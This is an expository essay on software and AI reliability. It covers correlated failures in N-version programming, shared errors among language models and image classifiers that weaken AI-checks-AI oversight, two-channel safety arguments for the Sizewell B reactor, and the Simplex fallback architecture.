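If programs fail independently, their individual failure rates determine how often two or more should fail on the same input. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that none fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting both that and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. For these programs, the expected number is about 127 of the million inputs, a figure given in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on Shape of Code, a software researcher's blog. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 inputs, almost ten times as many. At least five failed on 119 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. The excess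 was 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

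### The faults behind the coincident failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some of the others were simple slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path, so the program used whatever number was in memory, causing 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index for a list of coordinates, causing 1,297 failures.

The shared faults reported from the Knight–Leveson experiment were misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the programs used numbers with limited precision, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle does, so borderline comparisons came out wrong. Several programmers also tested whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them.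 That angle is 180 degrees if the chosen point lies between the other two and 0 degrees if it lies at one end, but more than one programmer forgot one of the cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs and no others.

Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared faults because compilers and tests catch random slips, while misconceptions are harder to find and so survive. If so, testing improves each program but makes the remaining faults less independent. They did not blame the specification for the shared faults. Distance and experience did little to prevent them. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

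Programs with different faults can still fail on the same inputs. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures because certain special-case inputs created problems in several parts of the solution. They concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent this.

### The critics and the reply

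Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a founder of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that their own experiments had produced different results, and that Knight and Leveson had measured only a "casual programming process" in which students worked alone on a small class assignment, with too little testing and no strict rules for communication. Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which compared their experiment with those of their critics.

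| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three programs | Did failures prove independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight–Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% | No |
| Chen (UCLA) | 7 | 32 | not reported | 10% | not tested |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% | not tested |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% | No |
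| UCLA/H | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |

None of the UCLA experiments had tested independence, so none could contradict Knight and Leveson's finding. Where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs were much worse than Knight and Leveson's, which had supposedly been written casually, although Kelly may have deliberately picked difficult inputs. In the UCLA/H experiment, the researchers had counted identical faults instead of coincident failures. They found one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and another among the five that later testing revealed. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that shared faults are more likely to remain after acceptance.

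Knight and Leveson answered the objection about scale by saying that both problems were small by industrial standards. The UCLA/H specification was 64 pages long, compared with 6 for theirs, because it dictated algorithms and intermediate results. This made the programs easier to compare but left the programmers less room to differ.

The NASA experiment best answers the complaint about method. According to Knight and Leveson, its programmers worked in much the same way as those in the UCLA/H experiment, one of the critics was on the team, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The critics were right that a single small problem could not show how strongly programs fail together in general, but Knight and Leveson had said so in 1986. They had concluded only that the assumption failed for the problem they tested, and that designers should not rely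 on it for critical systems without further evidence.

One objection has some force for supervision. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three programs as failed whenever two of them failed, even if their wrong answers differed. A critic objected that the group gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is true of an aircraft that has to keep flying. But a railway signal is safe when it turns red, and two different wrong answers do no harm there because they trigger the alarm.

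Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was again a geometric misconception. Many programs drew the circle that passes through all three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is much smaller if the points form a long, flat triangle.

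### Why some inputs cause many systems to fail

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. They consider all the programs a team might write for a given specification, and define an input's difficulty as the share of those programs that would fail on it. They treat two teams working separately as two independent draws from this collection, so the two programs fail independently on any particular input. But inputs differ in difficulty. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

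Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that each program fails on 1% of the easy inputs and 20% of the hard ones.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Program A fails | Program B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.409% |

The overall rate for one program is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Multiplying 2.9% by itself gives 0.084%. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.409%, nearly five times higher. Put another way, B fails on 2.9% of all inputs but on 14% of those on which A has failed, since 69% of A's failures occur on hard inputs. Writing θ for the difficulty of an input and E for the average over inputs, the general rule is

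$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Because the variance is never negative, programs from the same collection fail together at least as often as the product predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the problem gets worse as difficulty varies more.

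Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If a different tenth of the inputs in the example is hard for B, each program still fails on 2.9% of inputs. But 80% of inputs are now easy for both, so the joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.048%, lower than the 0.084% that independence would give. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, also concludes that systems whose designers force them to differ can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

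Nobody can measure the difficulty of every input. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) note in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that an engineer will usually know only a software system's overall failure rate, which does not determine how often two systems fail together. To justify assuming independence, the engineer must make the strong claim that difficulty does not vary at all for at least one of the two systems. Without that claim, multiplying the two failure rates is unjustified under the model, but the model does not give the number to use instead.

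### The two image classifiers again

The two classifiers that Fridman and colleagues compared on 50,000 photographs had top-1 error rates of 25.2% and 29.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 25.2% × 29.0% = 7.3% of the images. Both were actually wrong on about 20.2%, almost three times the prediction. This total includes the 10.7% of images on which they gave the *same* wrong label. A disagreement alarm could not catch those errors, which alone exceed the 7.3% predicted for all joint errors.

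VGG-16 was wrong on about 12% of the images ResNet-50 got right, but on about 80% of those ResNet-50 got wrong. The second network was therefore least reliable where the first had failed. If the errors had been independent and the wrong labels random, the two networks would have given the same wrong label to about four photographs instead of 5,330. That comparison is extreme because wrong labels aren't random, since a husky looks much more like a malamute than like a teapot. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the official labels. But the two networks had learned from the same photographs and are of the same general type, so there was little reason to expect them to find different images hard.

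### Shared errors among current models

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree a lot simply by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

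Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share we would expect from independent models with the same accuracy. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same cases. For the two image classifiers, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is about 86% and *c*<sub>exp</sub> about 60%, so κ is about 0.65.

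Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a supervisor would see them as a disagreement. Their version compares the probabilities that two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question, then corrects for accuracy in the same way. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

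Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models the average was 60%, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a test with more options it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but plausible options mislead a supervisor just as well. More accurate pairs again agreed more on their errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar effect outside multiple-choice tests. It tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios, and a pair's average capability predicted correlated behavior, while having the same provider did not, though seven models make only 21 pairs.

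Two models can fail together less often even as their errors become more similar. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the chance that a second model makes the same error rises from 50% to 70%. Undetected errors then fall from 10% to 3.5% of all answers, but the second model exposes only 30% of the first model's errors, down from 50%. As models improve, checking one with another may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

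Comparing models in pairs can understate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Voting cannot correct these errors, because none of the models gave the right answer. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also appear as a shared failure, but Chen found a similar excess of shared failures in programming tasks.

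In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of image network to recognize skin diseases. All five were wrong on the same 823 images. To estimate how many shared errors chance would produce, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. Typically, all five networks were wrong on only 0 to 3 images after a shuffle.

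They then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right on 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones, and among the difficult ones they missed every case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Because the dermatologists had learned in a completely different way from the networks, part of the difficulty must have come from the images themselves, some of which were blurred, and not just from the networks' shared training. A second reader, human or machine, can do little to correct such errors if it sees only the same image.

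### Evidence on what reduces the overlap

Buying the second system from another company helps only a little. In the test by Kim and colleagues with the 60% average, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than a comparable pair from different companies. On one mixed set of questions, Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. The AI-written programs studied by Ron and colleagues often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different programming languages. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

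Running the same model twice is an even weaker check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models on following paths through images. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colors in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There were so many possible sequences that chance could hardly explain this agreement.

A designer can do better by measuring how models behave instead of relying on their labels. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. Texts that compress to a much smaller size together than separately share a lot of structure. After correcting for length and for which characters the texts contained, they used this measure to pick the 200 most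 diverse groups of five models out of 501,942. On unrelated tests, these groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equal accuracy. This reduced errors by about a tenth without requiring any knowledge of the models' inner workings. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the models hardly differ to begin with.

Different training data ought to matter more, since the data largely determine which inputs are hard for a network. Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment supports this indirectly, because all three networks had the same gap in their training data. Changing a network's design but not its data looks less promising. Goel and colleagues conclude from a preliminary check that an alternative architecture may not be enough to make language models' errors more diverse.

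The difficulty model gives the clearest reason to use a different sensor or another kind of evidence. Darkness makes a scene hard for every network that relies only on camera images, but it does not affect radar. In the skin study, most of the difficult images whose labels the researchers could trace had a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. Examining the tissue under a microscope can settle cases that neither the networks nor the dermatologists could settle from a photograph, but this finding does not measure how often two sensors fail together. Two sensors are also not independent if the same faulty software processes their signals.

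People make somewhat different errors from vision models, even when they see the same image. *LAION-C* (2025) reports an error consistency between people and vision models of 0.15 to 0.45, lower than the 0.65 for the two classifiers above. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different images. It still suggests that a human checker will catch some errors that another network would miss, as long as the image contains enough information.

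Finally, engineers can look for shared weaknesses. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out which failures their components could have in common and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the components differ. Software engineers could test the special cases where several programs have failed before, or clarify an ambiguous specification. On two of the fifteen conditions, AI-written programs failed partly because the specification allowed two ways of calculating an angle, which gave different answers in borderline cases.

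### What diversity achieves on average

Failures can be far from independent and still coincide rarely enough for a second system to be very useful. By Knight and Leveson's own counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million, while two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13. So if one program failed, a randomly chosen second one would on average have exposed the failure more than 98% of the time by giving a different answer. If the programs had failed independently, two would have failed together on only 0.36 inputs in a million. Joint failures were therefore about 36 times more common than independence would predict, but still about 54 times rarer than failures of a single program.

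The same holds for voting. The majority of three randomly chosen programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million, nineteen times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been about one in a million. In the NASA experiment, three programs failed thirty times less often than one. The second classifier on ImageNet helped much less, since it exposed only 58% of the first one's errors. The 1986 programs differed in that they were already right on nearly every input, and one program accounted for about half of all their failures. That program mostly failed alone, so a second program could easily catch its errors.

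An outlier also exaggerates the benefit of voting in the 2026 rerun. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works very well against a single bad program but can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

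On an input that most programs get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single program. If each program has an 80% chance of failing on it, at least two out of three will fail about 90% of the time. This is why Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

An average is also a poor guide to the one pair that a designer installs. Someone who chose the two programs from 1986 that shared all 323 failures would have gained nothing on those inputs, and 200 acceptance tests would very probably not have revealed the overlap. The designer can reasonably expect a second system to help, but cannot claim that two systems that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together only once in a million. Knight and Leveson added that the money spent on writing several versions might improve safety more if it went into better testing or mathematical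 verification of one. Coding agents have since made extra versions cheap, so for ordinary programs most of the cost is now in finding out whether the versions fail on different inputs.

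## A complex system backed by a simple one: the Sizewell B reactor

Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two complex programs, but they can multiply a different pair of numbers if one system is so simple that it may have no dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. It grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s.

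### Two ways to shut down the reactor

Sizewell B has two protection systems, which Littlewood and Rushby call channels. Either one can trip the reactor, that is, shut it down to bring it to a safe state. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and a channel's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. The reactor fails to shut down when needed only if both channels fail on the same demand.

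The Primary Protection System runs about 100,000 lines of code. A bare shutdown system would need much less, but this one also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components to stay available. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no higher than one in a thousand.

The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does far less than the primary system and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby think its simplicity might have supported a claim that its design had no faults. Its parts could still break, but the calculation leaves out such failures, which engineers understand better than design faults.

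Installing a second copy of the primary system would not have had the same effect. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that identical copies share every software fault, and that such faults are the main common-cause concern in digital reactor control.

### What "possibly perfect" means

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. At Sizewell B, a perfect channel would never fail to trip (shut down) the reactor when it should. It could still break some detailed requirement, for instance by lighting the wrong lamp on a panel. A mathematical proof that the channel meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.

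Since nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect" and assign a probability to its being imperfect. This probability is different from a failure rate, because a channel counts as imperfect whether it would fail on one demand in a billion or on every demand.

### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the probability that the complex channel fails on demand, and *p<sub>B</sub>* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The reactor shuts down if the complex channel works on a given demand or if the simple channel is perfect. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails *and* the simple channel is imperfect.

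An imperfect simple channel might still handle a demand on which the complex channel fails. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it never does. The system's probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.

It remains to show that this joint probability is a product. The complex channel's failure is an event on one demand, while the simple channel's imperfection is a fixed property of its design, the same on every demand. Seeing the complex channel fail may reveal that the demand was a hard one, but a hard demand cannot put a fault into a faultless design. So, if we know *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>*, the two events are independent:

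$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns. One contains all possible demands, with a black ball for each demand on which the complex channel fails. The other contains all the programs that a team might have produced for the simple channel, with a black ball for each flawed program. Building the simple channel means drawing from the urn of programs, which doesn't affect which demand is drawn from the other urn. By contrast, when two channels each fail on some demands, both failures depend on the same draw of a demand, so the difficulty model adds a covariance term to the product of the two failure rates.

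With *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.001 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01, the possibilities are:

| Complex channel on this demand | Simple channel | Probability | Can the system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | 98.901% | No |
| Works | Imperfect | 0.999% | No |
| Fails | Perfect | 0.099% | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | 0.001% | Yes |

The system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, while the complex channel's figure of one in a thousand needs only 3,000.

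The result is an average, and there may be no actual reactor with that failure rate. If a hundred teams each built the simple channel and one made a fatal mistake, the protection system would never fail in the 99 plants with a perfect channel. In the remaining plant, under the pessimistic assumption, it would be no better than the complex channel alone and would fail once in a thousand demands until someone noticed the mistake. An operator who installs one of these channels doesn't know which kind it is.

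### Doubts about the two numbers

In practice nobody knows *p<sub>A</sub>* or *p<sub>B</sub>* exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about the two are still dependent. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, the simple channel could be based on the same misunderstanding.

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements are sound or muddled. If they are sound, *p<sub>A</sub>* is 0.0002 and *p<sub>B</sub>* is 0.002. If they are muddled, *p<sub>A</sub>* is 0.0018 and *p<sub>B</sub>* is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is

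$$\frac{0.0002 \times 0.002 + 0.0018 \times 0.018}{2} = 0.0000164$$

This is 64% higher than the product of the averages. The numbers are invented, and a stronger link between the two beliefs would widen the gap.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that concern about faults common to both channels is the only sound reason for such a link. They therefore put all of that concern into a separate number, *C*, the probability that some shared fault exists, and assume that the system is then certain to fail. Writing *P<sub>A</sub>* and *P<sub>B</sub>* for the assessor's average estimates when there is no shared fault, the bound becomes

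$$C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

They take *C* to be one in 100,000, following the British nuclear practice of not accepting a lower figure for common faults. With 0.001 and 0.01 for the two channels, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, twice the earlier result.

*C* also limits the benefit of a better simple channel. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works the same example with *P<sub>B</sub>* = 0.001 and gets a bound of about 1.1 in 100,000. Making the simple channel ten times less likely to be imperfect cuts the bound by less than half, and no improvement to either channel could bring it below 1 in 100,000. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues mention a claim of one failure in a billion demands for the combined safety systems of a later British reactor design. Littlewood and Rushby concede that their method may be too crude for such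 claims, because *C* combines true common faults with an assessor's inability to treat the two estimates as independent.

Another method avoids *C* by using only the assessor's confidence in each number. Someone who is 95% confident that *p<sub>A</sub>* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p<sub>B</sub>* is below one in 10,000 can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts. But the remaining 15% doubt can matter more than the claim. In a similar example by Zhao and colleagues, with 5% doubt about each number, the worst-case average failure probability was about 5%, because nothing ruled out a system that always failed in the doubtful cases. It fell to about 5 in a million once the assessor was also *certain* that neither number exceeded a modest limit.

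### How much evidence perfection takes

With this theorem, the safety argument depends on justifying a value for *p<sub>B</sub>*. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible for a simple, thoroughly analyzed channel, ideally one with computer-checked proofs. They chose the cautious end of that range for their example because, they admit, nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

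Testing does surprisingly little to help. A thousand trials without a failure are what we would expect from a perfect channel, but also from one that fails once in a million demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a probability of failure on demand no higher than some tiny number ε. If *p<sub>B</sub>* now stands for the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

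$$\varepsilon \times (1 - p_B) + p_A \times p_B$$

The added term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. Setting ε to zero gives the original theorem.

The system's bound depends heavily on the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reactor might have two demands a year for 50 years, in which case ε = 0.0001 gives a channel a 99% chance of never failing in the plant's lifetime. Yet with the earlier values of 0.001 and 0.01, this ε raises the bound from 1 to nearly 11 in 100,000. An ε of one in ten million would keep the bound close to 1 in 100,000 but would take far more evidence to establish.

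Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence is needed to show that the channel is quasi-perfect. They set ε at one in a million and loosely based their starting assumptions on the Knight–Leveson programs, six of which had never failed. Before any testing, they could say with 90% confidence only that the probability of the channel not being quasi-perfect was below 78%. This limit was still 74% after 100,000 tests without a failure, and fell to about 0.014% only after ten million. It takes several million tests to provide strong evidence against a failure rate of one in a million, so with realistic amounts of testing, most of the confidence has to come from simplicity and analysis.

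Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a problem with the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Under this assumption, the simple channel's failure rate must be either zero or at least as high as the complex channel's. That excludes a simple channel with one obscure flaw, which is arguably the most likely kind.

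This assumption does no harm in the original calculation, where it only makes the answer pessimistic. It causes problems when an assessor uses the model to learn from experience. Suppose the complex channel fails on a demand and the simple one shuts the reactor down. Under the assumption, an imperfect simple channel would have failed too, so this single success implies that the simple channel is perfect, and the model then predicts with certainty that the system will never fail.

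By contrast, a failure of the simple channel proves that the channel is imperfect and invalidates the argument, even if the complex channel shut the reactor down and nobody was in danger. Popov points out that an assessment based only on whether the whole system worked can miss such a failure. Operators who rely on the theorem therefore need a record of how each channel responded to every demand.

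### Unneeded shutdowns and aircraft monitors

If either channel can trip the reactor, either can also trip it needlessly. Adding the simple channel therefore makes missed shutdowns rarer but may make needless ones more common. The chance that the simple channel is perfect helps here too, because a channel that is perfect in this respect never trips needlessly. The rate of needless shutdowns it adds is at most the probability that it is imperfect in this way, multiplied by the rate at which it would trip needlessly if it were. For example, if there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that would cause one needless shutdown a year, it adds at most one per century on average.

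A missed shutdown can happen only when the reactor needs to shut down, which is rare. With two such demands a year and a 2 in 100,000 chance of failure on each, a shutdown would be missed about once in 25,000 years. Needless shutdowns can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby weigh each kind of failure by its consequences, and for a reactor a needless shutdown may cost only money.

An aircraft in flight can't simply switch itself off. Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to aircraft in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if the channel violates a safety property. Other equipment then takes over. The rate of undetected failures is at most

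$$M + F_A \times P_B$$

where *F<sub>A</sub>* is the complex channel's failure rate, *P<sub>B</sub>* the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and *M* the rate of failures in parts that the two share, such as sensors. A monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect would reduce the second term a thousandfold. Avoiding false alarms can be harder. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of the monitor being imperfect in that respect may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing can show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise one.

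Two incidents illustrate what can go wrong. In the first, on February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, but only the one rated healthier in a comparison sent commands. On this flight, that computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

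Littlewood and Rushby say the designers probably added that condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which could have triggered an alarm much earlier in the flight and would rarely raise a false one.

In the 1997 incident on American Airlines Flight 903, the monitor worked as its designers had specified. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. But the Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling that fast. The alarm reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument screens went blank while they were trying to recover. Proving the monitor's code correct would not have prevented this, because the error was in the property it checked.

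### When the complex channel is a neural network

The proof doesn't depend on how the complex channel works, so that channel could be a neural network. Engineers would need only its failure rate, which they can estimate without examining its internals. The estimate applies to one version of the network and one mix of situations, but errors in the estimate have a fairly limited effect on the bound. With *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01, if snow raised *p<sub>A</sub>* from 0.001 to 0.1, the bound would rise to only 0.001. Even if the network always failed, the bound would not exceed 0.01. This holds only if the claim that the simple channel is perfect also covers snow.

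The need for a safe state depends on the machine, not the network. A factory robot can usually stop, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft has to keep flying. The monitor version can handle this if something else can take over.

A property that a simple device can check is much harder to find on a road than at a reactor. At a reactor, sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow directly. On a road, the relevant property may be that no person is in the car's path, and recognizing a person usually takes another neural network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside, but they accept that the check may itself need AI for perception. Such a check can still be useful, but it can't plausibly be called perfect,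 so the designer again has two failure rates and doesn't know how often both systems will fail together.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a similar difficulty with deciding when to intervene. If that decision requires judgment under uncertainty, the decision logic may itself become complex or learned, and trust in the whole arrangement is then at least as hard to justify as trust in the original system.

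One compromise is to use machine learning only in the sensor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does this in an example, using conventional rules to check for danger because learned rules might be impossible to verify. But conventional rules can act only on what the sensor reports. If a network supplies both the planner and the monitor and overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing an empty road and raises no alarm, even though its rules are working correctly. In the aircraft formula, the network's errors are now part of *M*, which improving the monitor cannot reduce.

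Even in systems without machine learning, several channels can share a weak point in their signal processing. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 that suffered an upset near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the data on the wing's angle to the airflow. A designer can give the monitor its own sensors, but must still prevent the part that compares or switches between the channels from disabling both, which happened with the A340's fuel warning.

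The theorem fits best when the task is hard but the danger is easy to measure. Suppose an aircraft has to stay inside a fixed area. The network that flies it may be complex, but the guard only has to compare the aircraft's position with a boundary, which takes no AI. A strong claim for such a guard is plausible if it has its own source of position data and a safe way to end the flight, but the claim covers only the risk of leaving the area, not the risk of a collision inside it.

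## Learned controllers with a verified fallback: the Simplex architecture

A guard that keeps an aircraft inside a fixed area must act before the aircraft reaches the boundary, because turning around or landing takes room. The same is true of any machine that cannot stop instantly. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, gives a rule for how early to act when nobody can verify the main controller.

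The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work but that engineers do not trust, a simple fallback controller that they have analyzed thoroughly, and a safety monitor that switches control of the machine between the two controllers. As in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, the complex part can be a neural network. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other. According to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the simple controller's reliability matters more than how much the two controllers differ. They don't need to be as different as possible, which was the aim of N-version programming.

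### When the monitor takes over

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a much faster one. They can let the fast program reorder the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then check in a single pass that the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

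A controller's output is harder to check, because no simple test can show that a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the command might take the machine into a state from which the fallback controller could not recover. If so, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over. Otherwise the command takes effect, even if it is a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is complex and optimized for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that engineers had known for over 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

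For a car, the simplest fallback is to brake. Suppose that the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision and then slow the car by 6 m/s². A car moving at speed *v* travels 0.2*v* during the delay and *v*²/(2 × 6) while braking, so its stopping distance is

$$d = 0.2v + \frac{v^2}{12}$$

From 15 m/s (34 mph), the car needs 3 + 18.75 m, or about 22 m, to stop. From 30 m/s it needs 6 + 75 = 81 m. If something is standing in the lane, the monitor must act before the gap falls below that distance. At 30 m/s, if the monitor waits until the gap is 60 m, the car will still be moving at about 16 m/s when it hits the obstacle.

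The rule refers to the next state because the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and a car moving at 30 m/s is 85 m from the obstacle. If the learned controller holds its speed, the gap at the next check will be 82 m, which is still enough to stop. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², the gap will be almost the same, but the stopping distance will have grown to 82.6 m. The monitor must therefore reject the acceleration, even though the car could still stop in time if it braked now.

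### A pendulum and a rover

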